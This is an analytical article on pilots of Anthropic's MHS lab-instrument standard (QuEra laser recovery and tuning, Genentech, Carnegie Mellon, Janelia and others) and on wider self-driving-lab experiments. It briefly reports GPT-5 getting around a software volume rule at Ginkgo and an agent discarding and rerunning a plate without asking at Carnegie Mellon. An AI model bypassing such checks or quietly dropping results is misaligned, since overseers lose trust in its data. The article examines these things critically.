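QuEra's quantum computers store information in individual atoms, which they control with lasers. The atoms respond properly only if the laser has the right frequency. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) gives an illustrative tolerance of 1 kHz either way, which for infrared light is a few parts in a trillion. Temperature, vibration and air pressure shift the frequency throughout the day, and layers of automatic feedback correct it. The laser is "locked" while the feedback keeps it at the right frequency.

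The lock is hard to restore because this laser, a titanium-sapphire type, does not tune smoothly. Filters inside it favour certain frequencies, called modes. A coarse filter allows a few widely spaced modes, a finer one divides the range further, and a fast-moving piezo element makes the last small corrections. A hard enough knock moves the laser into a neighbouring mode, and the fine controls cannot bring it back. The laser may then appear locked while the feedback holds it steady at the wrong frequency.

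To recover the laser, an expert sweeps the coarse control far enough to dislodge it, eases off in time to catch the right mode, and checks the result against an absolute wavelength reference. This takes 5 to 10 minutes, plus a drive to the laboratory if the problem occurs at night.

QuEra had already automated recovery from common disturbances, and its Aquila machine runs with more than 99% uptime, but rarer and more severe faults remained. According to QuEra's press release (2026), four specialists wrote a recovery script for these by hand, and it handled only the failures they had thought to list. noze reports that the script copied an expert's actions step by step, took about 150 seconds per attempt and worked 58% of the time.

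### How Claude wrote a new recovery script

In spring 2026 QuEra gave Claude the same problem. MHS connected the agent to about $700,000 of equipment on a testbed, a laser system set aside for experiments. QuEra says the work took place on the testbed and that live machines come next, although Anthropic describes the agent as controlling parts of the laser system "inside its quantum machines".

noze describes a loop of four roles, each filled by a fresh instance of Claude:

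- The first proposed a change that might make recovery faster or more reliable.
- The second wrote the change into the script.
- The third ran the script on the real laser and logged every step.
- The fourth read the log and decided what to change.

The loop ran hundreds of times overnight with nobody present. By morning, recovery took about six seconds and worked 96% of the time.

The old script ran its whole sequence whatever had happened. Most of the improvement came from Claude replacing that sequence with a decision tree, which reads the instruments before choosing the steps. If the frequency has barely moved, the new script adjusts only one or two controls. It reports success only when the signal from an optical cavity confirms a lock and the measured wavelength matches the target, which guards against the wrong-mode trap.

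QuEra's engineers set the scope, reviewed every step and decided what would count as proof. Evgeny Ostroumov, the project's laser specialist, more than once stopped the agent from pursuing ideas that looked right but were wrong. noze adds that Claude could not diagnose hardware faults, and that some experiments were paused all night while it waited for a person's approval.

The finished controller is a deterministic script written by an AI model, and no AI model runs while it recovers the laser. QuEra's test results therefore show how well the script works, not how reliably Claude would recover a laser by reasoning about each fault as it happened.

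### What 695 recoveries in 700 can show

QuEra tested the script by disturbing the laser on purpose, 100 times in each of seven ways. The disturbances included a blocked beam, vibration, electrical noise, and small and large jumps in frequency. With no information about which one had occurred, the script returned the laser to its target 695 times out of 700, or 99.3%. Faults that left the wavelength unchanged took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds to clear, and the largest jumps took roughly 10 to 14 seconds. The slowest of these recoveries was about 20 times faster than an expert's best time of five minutes.

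If the 700 trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate (by Wilson's method) would run from about 98.3% to 99.7%. That range excludes a true success rate of 97%, but is too wide to distinguish 98.5% from 99.5%.

The trials were probably not fully independent, because QuEra says the five misses had one shared cause, a condition of the rig rather than a fault in the script's logic. The calculation treats every trial as independent, so its interval is too narrow as a forecast for another day or another laser. Without the five misses, 695 successes in 695 trials would put the lower limit at about 99.5%. But if the rig condition returned and lasted all night, the script could do far worse than 98%. QuEra doesn't name the condition or say how often it occurs, and a customer's machine will have other conditions that cause misses.

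QuEra's article does not break down the misses by type of fault either. If all five were of one type, the success rate for that type would be 95%. The overall figure also gives each type equal weight, though some faults will be much more common than others in a working machine.

The five misses did little harm. Each time, the script correctly reported failure, and the laser was back on target before the next trial. QuEra reports no false successes, which would let a computation continue with the wrong light without anyone knowing to discard the result. Zero in 700 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, again assuming independent trials.

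noze calls the 700-trial test blind, but it also describes the disturbances as "the same randomised set". If Claude had practised on those disturbances while it developed the script, the test shows how the script handles familiar faults and gives less reason to expect success with new ones.

The spontaneous faults are useful because nobody chose them. The testbed stands in a working laboratory where people walk past, and the laser hopped modes 43 times on its own over the weeks of the pilot. The system recovered every time, though that alone puts the lower limit of the true recovery rate at only about 92%. QuEra's two accounts differ on what performed the recoveries. The article describes them as automatic, while the press release credits "the AI agent". The finished script existed for only part of the pilot, so earlier versions may have handled some of the recoveries.

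### Tuning the lock

Claude's second task at QuEra was to improve the laser's lock. Twelve feedback settings determine how much noise remains in the laser's frequency. Each affects the others, and no formula gives the best combination. A specialist usually adjusts them while watching one part of the noise spectrum. Claude recalculated the entire spectrum after every change, over about 12,500 evaluations. If a setting made the laser lose its lock, the system reversed it, and none of the evaluations caused a mode hop.

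QuEra says Claude's new settings cut residual frequency noise by a factor of five. The lock had been dropping 1.6 times an hour when unattended. With the new settings, it did not drop during a test of roughly 19 hours, compared with about 30 drops expected at the old rate.

QuEra measured the laser light's noise with a separate instrument that the optimisation could not influence, because a reading taken inside a feedback loop can be misleading. The loop pushes its own sensor's reading towards zero and can copy the sensor's errors onto the laser, so the reading can look excellent while the light stays noisy. QuEra compared Claude's settings with those of an experienced specialist who, according to noze, had retuned the laser from scratch without seeing Claude's result.

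The manual settings and Claude's gave indistinguishable results across most of the measured range. Near 220 kHz, however, the manual settings left a resonance where the loop made the laser noisier than it would be with no lock. Claude's settings reduced the noise there roughly a thousandfold. A measure related to linewidth, the spread of the laser's frequency, improved from 58 to 21 kHz.

This is the best-controlled result from any of the partners, since it includes a human comparison and an outcome that the agent could not improve by exploiting its own sensor. But it covers only one laser and one specialist's tune. The agent may also have done better largely because it could see the 220 kHz resonance, which the instruments people normally watch during tuning do not show. A specialist with the full spectrum on screen might have removed it too.

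Claude then tuned the laser at a second wavelength overnight, unattended. The resulting lock was about ten times quieter than before and passed every acceptance test. QuEra says this replaced weeks of hands-on work. Unlike recovery, tuning still needs a running AI model, and QuEra plans to package the tuning process as a standalone tool.

### Where the accounts of QuEra's work differ

noze's summary and QuEra's own publications do not agree on every number.

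| | QuEra | noze |
|---|---|---|
| Time to write the old recovery script | Two to three weeks | Several months |
| Noise reduction from tuning | Fivefold, in residual frequency noise | About tenfold, from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts of residual error |
| Size of the tuning search | About 12,500 evaluations | 363 experiments over 16 hours |

The first difference affects any claim about time saved. The specialists may have spent two to three weeks working over a period of several months, but neither source explains the gap. QuEra also says that its MHS pilot took weeks to bring up. On QuEra's own figures, then, the first project with Claude and MHS was not clearly faster than writing the old script by hand, although the weeks spent on the pilot may include the tuning work. The script itself did improve, from 58% success in about 150 seconds to 99.3% in seconds. QuEra clearly saved time only with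 the second wavelength.

The two noise figures may describe different quantities. The millivolt figure is the error that Claude was directly trying to reduce, so it is more susceptible to the problem of measuring inside the loop. The safest figure to quote is the smaller improvement over the specialist's settings measured with the outside instrument, a factor of about 2.8 in linewidth. The counts of experiments and evaluations are compatible if each experiment contained a few dozen evaluations, though neither source describes the search that way.

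### Genentech and the bubbles

Genentech used MHS for the BCA assay, a standard protein test, on a bench with a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader. Claude had to find good pipetting speeds for two liquids, water and a solution of the protein bovine serum albumin. Thick liquids flow through a pipette more slowly, so a speed that works for water can deliver the wrong volume of a protein solution.

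Claude tried different speeds and compared each transfer with one that an expert had made on the same plate. According to noze, Claude settled on about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for the protein solution. The typical difference from the expert's transfer (the root-mean-square error) was 0.016 for water and 0.181 for protein, about 11 times larger. noze gives no unit for these errors, so readers can't judge whether the protein error is small enough for the assay. Genentech's automation experts called the speeds reasonable for that set-up. Their assessment helps rule out nonsensical speeds, but it doesn't establish that these are the best ones or that Claude found them faster than an expert would have.

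Claude handled some failures alone, such as when the machine did not pick up a pipette tip or detect the liquid level. It could not handle bubbles, which form easily in viscous solutions. Bubbles change the volume the pipette draws up, interfere with the level sensor and spoil the final optical reading. Claude mistook the resulting errors for a software problem and retried in the same well with different settings, but each retry stirred the liquid and made more foam.

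The experts then told Claude that bubbles were the cause and advised it to move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed this advice for the rest of the run, and the team saved the lesson as reusable instructions for handling liquids.

The agent's mistake is understandable, because a level sensor's error code looks much the same whether the cause is a bad setting or foam. A tag warning that repeated mixing makes protein solutions foam might have helped. A camera might have too, as one did at Tetsuwan. Genentech called the project a proof of concept. The figures noze cites cover pipetting and do not compare the automated assay's protein measurements with those from the usual method.

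### Eight hours at Carnegie Mellon

The Carnegie Mellon pilot comes closest to testing Anthropic's claim that MHS cuts integration from weeks to "hours or minutes". The team's mismatched equipment was spread across three computers, and writing the drivers and coordinating software took about eight hours. According to noze, a vendor usually takes several weeks to build such a set-up.

Eight hours for that bench is impressive, but it may not cover the same work as the weeks a vendor takes, which often include testing, documentation, training and waiting for access to the site. noze does not say whether the eight hours are elapsed time or the total for everybody involved. It also doesn't report how much maintenance the drivers have needed since, which matters most for the plate reader with its on-screen buttons.

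The team used the bench for dose-response experiments, which measure how a substance's effect changes with its concentration. The liquid handler prepares a serial dilution, a row of wells each holding a fixed fraction of the previous well's concentration. The plate reader measures the response in each well, and software fits a curve to the readings.

In the first run the highest concentration was 200 micrograms per millilitre. The response had saturated, so the strongest doses all gave about the same maximum reading and little information about the shape of the curve. The fit was poor, with an R² (the share of the variation in the readings that the curve accounts for) below 0.9. The agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration, repeated the experiment on a fresh plate and accepted the new result without asking anyone.

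A trained scientist would probably have done the same. But routinely repeating an experiment until the curve fits well can mean discarding correct but inconvenient results. One rerun with an obvious cause doesn't suggest that this happened at Carnegie Mellon. A laboratory that lets an agent make such decisions would still want it to keep the data from every run it rejects and report why.

Anthropic says the experiments ran about three times faster than before. It doesn't say how many experiments the figure covers or which earlier procedure was the baseline. If people previously carried plates between the machines, much of the gain could come from eliminating waits, which a conventional scheduling program can also do. The team separately induced six faults to see whether the system would block unsafe actions.

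### Shared state at Janelia

Virginie Ruetten of Janelia studies how sleep helps the body recover from stress. Her two-photon microscope, which uses a scanning laser to image deep inside living tissue, needed seven programs from different vendors, and someone had to start them in a fixed order. The detectors ran through MATLAB, a technical computing program, and the cameras ran through different software.

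This is a common problem with such microscopes. MBF Bioscience says its program already controls scanners, stages and focusing devices from many makers. The hard part is connecting the images to the rest of the experiment, such as the equipment that delivers a stimulus or films the animal. Scientists often write scripts for this that are tailored to one laboratory.

With MHS, Ruetten replaced the seven separate programs with a single state dictionary, Bast's shared table of current values. Adding a camera used to take several days and now takes minutes. According to noze, Ruetten found that integration work no longer grows with the number of devices. The total does still grow, because each device needs its own driver, but nobody has to revisit the existing connections.

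Also at Janelia, Arco Bast used MHS to steer a microscope across a sample of neurons, change its depth and capture side views in real time. Bast told Buntz that "the iteration cycle is much faster", but gave no measurements.

Janelia is the least independent of the partners, since MHS grew out of its own work and would be expected to fit its microscopes. Janelia's report is still informative, because most of the benefit Ruetten describes does not require an AI model to run the experiment. An agent may have written some of the drivers faster than a person would, but the shared design saves work when a new camera arrives.

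### Smaller projects in Washington and California

Zihao Song, a PhD student at the University of Washington, connected six instruments in under a week, including writing the drivers, or about one working day per instrument. That is slower than the "hours or minutes" Anthropic gives for a whole set-up, but still quick for one student.

Song built a dashboard for monitoring the instruments remotely and a system that passes plates between a robotic arm and a liquid handler without collisions. An agent also supervised qPCR, a method that copies a chosen piece of DNA through cycles of heating and cooling while measuring how much there is. The agent watched the curve of measured DNA, which climbs steeply before levelling off, and stopped the machine at the right moment.

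Neither Anthropic nor noze says how many qPCR runs or handovers there were, or how often the agent stopped at the wrong time. A fixed rule, such as stopping when the signal crosses a set level, might also work. Song's result is good evidence that one person can quickly connect a bench of different instruments, but without a comparison it is weaker evidence that the qPCR needed an AI model.

Tetsuwan Scientific connected MHS to ResearchOS, its software for automated biology, and used qPCR to help citizen scientists study pollution in San Pedro Creek, California. During the work, a camera showed bubbles in a reagent tube that the robotic arm was holding. The system searched the laboratory for other connected devices, found a centrifuge, and sent a Slack message proposing to spin the tube gently.

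At Genentech, by contrast, Claude made the foam worse. The Tetsuwan system had an image of the bubbles and a list of machines that might remove them, and it proposed the action to a person before taking it. The two incidents suggest that sensors and a view of the whole laboratory can make up for some gaps in a model's physical understanding, but two incidents with different liquids and software are not enough to establish this.

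Tetsuwan's largest data set has little to do with MHS. The company measured 9,143 dispenses of four liquids under 1,508 conditions to improve the software that turns a scientist's protocol into machine instructions. noze reports that the resulting model predicted the precision of repeated dispensing about 12% more accurately than the manufacturer's specification. The model did better in 31 of 45 runs, with a p-value of about 0.001 on a sign test, which measures how often chance alone would produce a split this uneven.

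That p-value does not follow from the numbers given. For 31 wins and 14 losses, the two-sided sign test gives about 0.016. A value near 0.001 is possible if a few of the 14 runs were ties, because the test leaves ties out. The result would pass the usual 0.05 threshold either way.

### How much of the gain comes from the standard

Each pilot changed several things at once. The laboratory got a common interface, an AI model began to write code and run tests, and a team gave an old problem fresh attention. To separate the effects of these changes, someone would need to give the same agent the same equipment twice, once through MHS and once through ordinary drivers and manuals. Zhu and Cai similarly say that MHS should be compared with earlier software interfaces. None of the partners has reported a test of the same agent with and without MHS. They compared the combination of Claude and MHS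 with manual work, older scripts or a vendor's usual schedule.

Other experiments suggest that much of the speedup comes from the model. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what the company's models can do, gave Claude Opus 4.7 four robot tasks that two human teams had completed earlier. The team without Claude had taken 361 minutes and the team with Claude's help 181, while Opus 4.7 alone took under 10. The people and the model varied in that comparison but the interface did not, so it shows how much faster hardware work can become without a change of interface.

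Agents can also operate much simpler setups than those of Anthropic's partners. In *I gave Claude a laser*, an experimental physicist describes connecting Claude to a laser diode, a power supply and a light meter, and finding its understanding of the physics surprisingly good. *GPT-5.6 Sol Automates Qubit Calibration at MIT* (Cross, 2026), a news item, describes a task closer to QuEra's. A group connected an OpenAI model to its equipment to calibrate superconducting qubits, the basic units of another kind of quantum computer. Cross reports savings of months. The item is weak evidence for the size of the saving, but it suggests that another company's model can do this sort of work.

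Evidence from outside the MHS preview also suggests that the interface matters. *PACE-SIMS* (2026) describes an AI agent that oversees secondary ion mass spectrometry, a technique that knocks atoms off a material's surface to find out what it contains. Its developers found that "the bulk of the work" was building the software services that connect the agent to the instrument. Those services also contain the safety limits, and the agent cannot perform any operation they don't include. If that experience is typical, a standard that let laboratories reuse such services would save more time than a somewhat better model would.

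*PACE-SIMS* also argues that an agent is still useful once this layer exists, because it can deal with unforeseen problems during a measurement that uses up the specimen and so can't be repeated. QuEra's laser, by contrast, can lose and regain its lock thousands of times, so Claude could practise until a fixed script was good enough to replace the agent.

This may explain why QuEra gives most credit to the live testbed rather than to the standard or the model. It says that the pilot's "single biggest enabler was a physical training ground". An agent with the same testbed and ordinary drivers might have reached a similar decision tree. MHS probably made the equipment quicker to connect and safer to leave running overnight, but QuEra has published no figures for either benefit.

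The shared interface's contribution seems to differ between partners. At QuEra, the model and the testbed probably did most to improve recovery. The interface did more to help Janelia add new cameras quickly. Its contribution to Carnegie Mellon's eight-hour result is the hardest to judge, because a capable coding agent might have written custom connections to the same three machines in a similar time. A standard should do better than custom code when a second laboratory installs the same instrument and can reuse the first one's driver, but none of the reported results includes such a case. QuEra's second wavelength shows only that lessons carry over within one laboratory, on the same equipment.

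*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* offers a cheap way to run part of the missing comparison. Its benchmark gives agents tasks on virtual instruments. One language model reviews the code and the sequence of events, and another scores the work against set criteria after the researchers remove anything that identifies the agent. Someone with access to MHS could run one agent through such tasks many times with each kind of interface. Tests on real equipment would still have to follow, because virtual instruments would not reveal problems like Genentech's foam.

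The results are harder to generalise because Anthropic selected the partners, and nobody outside knows whether other early projects went badly. Most partners had good equipment and people who could judge the agent's work, which an ordinary laboratory may lack. The accounts also appeared on or around the day of the launch, when Anthropic and its partners all had reasons to present the work favourably. Several accounts report failures, including Genentech's foam and QuEra's hardware faults that Claude could not diagnose, which makes the rest more believable. QuEra's two publications do not give the cost of running Claude for hundreds of overnight cycles.

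As of early December 2026, there is no sign that an outside laboratory has repeated any of the pilots or that the partners have published later results. Carnegie Mellon's team plans to release its drivers, and another laboratory with the same liquid handler, arm and plate reader could then use them to measure how much of the eight hours it saves.

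## What experiments with AI-run laboratories have shown

None of the MHS pilots measured the value of the interface separately from the value of the model. Published experiments with self-driving laboratories offer indirect evidence, because in most of them the researchers connected the machines before the AI started work. An easier connection might not have prevented the problems that followed.

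### How the loop works

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the loop that a self-driving laboratory follows. The system starts from a model of the results so far, selects the next experiment, translates it into a protocol, runs the protocol on the machines, analyses the data, updates the model and repeats the cycle. A device standard such as MHS helps with translating experiments into protocols and running them. The other steps depend on a good way of choosing experiments and on measurements that people can trust.

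Laboratories usually choose experiments by Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far, and for each untested recipe the model gives a predicted result and a margin of uncertainty. A scoring rule then picks the recipe to try. One common rule is expected improvement:

EI(*x*) = E[max(0, *f*(*x*) − *b*)]

Here *f*(*x*) is the unknown result of recipe *x*, *b* is the best result so far, and E is the average over the results that are plausible under the model.

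Suppose a chemist's best yield is 59%. The model predicts 60% for recipe A, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and 55% for recipe B, with a standard deviation of 15. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the expected improvement is about 1.1 points for A and 4.2 for B. The method selects B despite its lower predicted yield, because B could turn out far better and a bad result uses up only one experiment.

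That reasoning fails if a bad result can also break the equipment. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a fuller score, which adds the information an experiment would provide and subtracts its cost and risk. In practice, laboratories often leave risk out of the score and instead put fixed limits in the machines' software.

A language model in this loop can choose the experiments itself, set up an optimiser that chooses them, turn a scientist's request into machine instructions, or interpret the results.

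### Early systems

Ross King and colleagues, then at Aberystwyth University, reported in 2009 on a robot scientist called Adam. Biologists had not identified the genes that encode the enzymes for some known reactions in yeast. Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism to propose candidate genes. It then took strains that lacked those genes, grew them on different nutrients, and compared their growth. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and the results supported 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence. The team confirmed some of the conclusions by hand. Adam's hardware was custom-built for this one kind of experiment.

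In 2020, the University of Liverpool avoided some of that custom work by using a mobile robot that moved around a laboratory as a chemist would and used the instruments where they stood. Over eight days, the robot ran 688 experiments on mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from water. It used Bayesian optimisation to choose among ten ingredients, and found mixtures six times more active than the starting ones. The robot carried samples between machines that were not physically connected, but its software still had to control each machine.

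Coscientist, which Boiko and colleagues described in 2023, used a language model, GPT-4, to plan experiments. According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, the model could search the internet and documentation, run code, and use laboratory automation. The system planned and ran palladium-catalysed cross-couplings, a standard way of joining two carbon-based molecules. The model wrote the instructions for the liquid handler, but people still carried the plates between machines.

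### The A-Lab dispute

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how computer predictions supplied the target compounds and machine learning suggested recipes based on the published literature. Robots mixed and heated the ingredients. Software then identified the product by X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged. If the target compound was not the main product, the system tried another recipe.

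The paper was first titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. According to Chemistry World, it originally claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets, a 71% success rate, after 17 days of 21 experiments a day.

Leslie Schoop of Princeton, Robert Palgrave of University College London and several co-authors reanalysed the diffraction data and concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues) that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They said the automated analysis fitted many of the patterns poorly, so a reported match did not establish that the target material was present.

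Their other main objection was that the predictions ignored disorder. The predictions gave every element its own fixed position in the crystal, but in real crystals similar metals often share positions at random. The disordered material is a different compound from the predicted one, and chemists may have known about it for decades. The critics judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials.

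A-Lab's leader, Gerbrand Ceder, replied with further evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* also reports that he conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality [XRD] refinement on these samples". He said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

The journal later published a formal correction. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science". The word no longer appears in the original paper's title. The team reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand and upheld the system's conclusion for 36 of 40 compounds, with the other four inconclusive. They removed one more compound because the training data had included it by mistake. That leaves 36 successes from 57 targets, or 63%.

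In the correction, the original team withdrew the claim of discovery but mostly defended the claim of synthesis. The team did the reanalysis itself, but outside reviewers checked it. A-Lab therefore remains good evidence that robots can run solid-state chemistry for weeks. Its weak point was interpreting the results, and the robots made this worse by producing doubtful results faster than specialists could check them.

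### GPT-5 and protein production at Ginkgo

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with an automated laboratory in Boston, ran the largest of the recent experiments. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes protein without living cells. The reaction needs DNA that encodes the protein, lysate (the contents of broken-open cells) and a mixture of salts, sugars and other chemicals. These ingredients affect one another, so the best mixture is hard to find by intuition.

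Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments over six months in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. In each round, GPT-5 designed 384-well plates, most with 78 mixtures in four copies plus controls. Software rejected any design that broke the rules on layout, reagents or volumes. The laboratory then dispensed the liquids, incubated them, usually for 20 hours, and measured how much of a green fluorescent protein each well had made. GPT-5 received the results and designed the next plates.

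The six rounds covered 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives totals of more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures for the whole project. The cheapest mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous best of $698, and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

#### Where the saving came from

Ginkgo took its baseline from another group's published result. It priced that result with the same unit costs as its own mixtures, but did not report testing them side by side. The $422 figure also comes from tests that people ran by hand in 2-millilitre tubes. The same mixture made 3.04 grams per litre in the tubes but 0.29 in the automated plates, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid. Another of the best mixtures made 0.72 grams per litre in plates and cost $430 a gram in tubes.

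The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of reaction divided by the grams of protein it yields. The baseline cost $1,676 a litre. The new mixture cost about $1,283 a litre, or 23% less, based on $422 a gram and a yield of 3.04 grams per litre. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the baseline's cost, and all six of the best new mixtures used less of both. But the standard protocol dispensed those smaller amounts into every reaction by default, so much of the saving per litre seems to come from the set-up rather than GPT-5's choices. GPT-5 still had to find a mixture that gave a high yield with less lysate.

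The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, after Ginkgo's staff had improved the DNA and the lysate. GPT-5 had also gained internet access, data-analysis tools, more detailed results and the paper that reported the earlier record. Smith and colleagues did not run a conventional optimiser, a human team or random mixtures under the same conditions, so nobody can say how much GPT-5 contributed. Before it received that paper, however, GPT-5 had suggested several ingredients that were important to the earlier record.

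#### What people still did

Ginkgo's staff wrote every protocol that controlled the machines. They prepared the reagents, loaded and unloaded the equipment, and bought the additional chemicals GPT-5 recommended. When GPT-5 wrote in its notes that copies of the same mixture gave very different results, people investigated, diluted some stock solutions so the machine could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solids. Typical variation within a plate then fell to 17%, from more than 40% on some early plates.

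Only two of the 480 plates had a fundamental design error. On one, GPT-5 got around a volume rule and overfilled the wells. On the other, it divided by the wrong number when converting nanolitres to microlitres, so the wells received only glucose and ribose. The low error rate partly reflects the software check. The team asked for twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail.

OpenAI acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one cell-free system. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, six appeared on a standard gel and a more sensitive test detected nine.

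Ginkgo had solved interoperability before GPT-5 was involved. Each instrument sits on a cart with its own robotic arm, a track carries plates between carts, and one program schedules them all. GPT-5 only filled in a structured description of a plate, so it never had to operate a centrifuge or a plate reader. The main remaining difficulties were dispensing, oxygen supply and reagent quality.

### Language models against the standard method

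OpenAI's experiment leaves open whether a language model chooses experiments better than ordinary Bayesian optimisation. Two studies from September 2025 gave opposite answers. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* tested models without tools and found that they hardly used the results of earlier experiments. Giving them random feedback barely changed their choices, and they did worse than classical methods. But *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* found that leading models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on most of the datasets of recorded reactions it used.

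The two results are compatible if the models succeed mainly by remembering chemistry, because they could then do well on familiar reactions and badly on new ones. Möller, Bai and colleagues take roughly this view in *La Agente Óptima* (2026). They cite an experiment by Gupta and colleagues in which scrambling the results barely changed an agent's performance, which suggests that it was relying on prior knowledge.

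Prior knowledge is useful at the start of an experimental campaign. *Synthesizing like a chemist* (2026) used a language model to extract advice on making thin films from the literature. Starting recipes based on that advice beat recipes spread evenly across the range of possibilities, with the largest gains in the first few samples. The study also warns that reported speed-ups from self-driving laboratories vary by more than a factor of 100, depending partly on the threshold for success and the size of the campaign.

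#### A test without chemical knowledge

Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed prior knowledge from the comparison in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*. A robot mixed red, yellow and blue food colouring with water, and a plate reader measured how much light the mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. The task was to match the absorbance of a hidden target mixture. Claude Opus 5 received only numbers labelled *x* and *y*, with no indication that they described dyes. It could write and run Python code but could not search the web.

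| Target | Experiments needed by Bayesian optimisation | Experiments needed by Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | No match within 48 | 11 |

Claude could not have matched the targets from memory, so the 2025 finding that models ignore feedback does not apply to this agent. It began each campaign with an equal mixture of the four liquids and then tried each liquid alone. It fitted several kinds of equation to those results and refined the best recipe.

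The comparison put Bayesian optimisation at a disadvantage, though. It had to spend its first 12 experiments on random mixtures. A mixture's absorbance is also roughly the sum of what each dye contributes. Claude could try an equation of that form, while the optimiser's general-purpose model had to learn the pattern from data. A statistician who knew about the dyes could have given the optimiser a better model. Each method also had only one attempt per target, and if the two were equally good, one or the other would still win all three by chance about a quarter of the time.

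#### Tests against chemists

*Can We Automate Scientific Reasoning in Closed Loop Experiments*, from the University of Liverpool, reports that language models alone sometimes beat both Bayesian optimisation and combinations of the two methods. In July 2026, however, the same group, led by Andrew Cooper, published a harder test, *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, which Möller and colleagues summarise.

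Chemists and a language model each had 160 experiments to find a good catalyst in a search with 25 variables. The chemists tried more varied recipes and found a catalyst that was more active, on average, than those from two independent runs of the model. The model kept to a narrow group of recipes and made reasoning errors that people discovered only by reading its work. But it spent only about one hour thinking, compared with 34.7 person-hours for the chemists, and ran experiments at twice their rate.

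Möller and colleagues built an agent called Óptima that divides the work between a language model and a Bayesian optimiser. The model sets up the campaign and writes a program for it, the optimiser makes the routine choices, and the model steps in when something needs judgement. They tested Óptima on a light-driven reaction in a flow reactor, where chemicals react as they move through a tube, and compared it with an earlier human-directed campaign on the same equipment.

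The agent reached a yield of 58.8% in 23 experiments. The human-directed campaign reached 70.9% in 50 experiments, and 63.9% after using the same consumables budget as the agent. The agent's campaign cost 13% less overall, even though running the model cost more than the chemicals, and it used 39% as much starting material. Two of the agent's experiments gave no yield, compared with 27 of the human-directed ones. Each side ran only one campaign, so the difference in yield could be partly luck.

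In these experiments, people did better when the search was wide and the chemistry unfamiliar, and agents did better when time or materials were short. The connection to the machines did not decide the outcome in either comparison with chemists.

### When the measurement is wrong

Óptima had a more serious problem on another machine, which measures the angle at which a droplet meets a surface. The agent had to find a mixture of ethanol and detergent with an angle of 65°. Its script recorded every failed experiment as 180°, the worst possible result. One early suggestion failed because it needed more ethanol than the equipment could supply, and the false 180° steered the next eight suggestions towards mixtures with little ethanol.

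Two later measurements in a promising region failed because a light behind the droplet had moved slightly and the camera software could not find the droplet's edge. The script recorded these as 180° too, and so marked some of the best candidates as terrible. A person traced the fault to the light. The agent had no information about the light, but when it reviewed the results it distinguished missing measurements from bad ones. It restarted the search with the 18 valid results, and its best mixture reached 67.8°. It concluded that 65° was probably out of reach with those two ingredients.

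The interface had passed the agent either a number or nothing, so the agent could not tell a bad mixture from a bad photograph. On the flow reactor, the agent could retrieve the raw data. When the first experiment there gave a yield of exactly zero, the operator asked the agent to investigate. It retrieved the raw spectrum, found no real peak where the product should appear, and confirmed that the reaction had failed rather than the instrument.

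Other groups use cameras for the same purpose. CRESt, a platform from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that searches for fuel-cell catalysts, combines Bayesian optimisation with a model that handles text and images. According to *Accelerating multimetallic catalyst discovery with robotics and agentic AI*, the model monitors the experiments through cameras and proposes fixes when it detects something unusual. MIT reported in 2025 that CRESt had tested more than 900 compositions and found one that delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. The result supports the platform as a whole but doesn't show how many failures the cameras caught.

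*Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) describes a way to keep an agent from redefining success partway through a campaign. The researcher fixes the measure of success before the campaign starts, and the agent has to judge each change by it. In one case, an agent ran 151 experiments in 20.8 hours, about one every eight minutes, to set up a nuclear magnetic resonance instrument. Fixing the measure does not help if the sensor used to calculate it is faulty.

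### Language models that operate robots

An agent would recover from more physical failures if it could see what had happened and move things itself. In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), the MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola argues that language models may soon do this well. An agent would use a robot as it now uses a web browser, by sending commands over the internet. Existing robots would need only software that gives the agent access to their sensors and motors.

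Isola's essay lists three earlier objections: models respond too slowly, judge space poorly and do not understand physical cause and effect. Isola thinks newer models are weakening these objections, and cites several demonstrations and a study by Anthropic as evidence, but acknowledges that models are still slow and less reliable than dedicated systems.

#### Anthropic's simulated arm

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on several kinds of simulated robot. The most relevant to a laboratory is a fixed arm that moves objects in a kitchen. When a model had to specify each movement of the gripper from camera images, the success rate ranged from zero to 5.5%.

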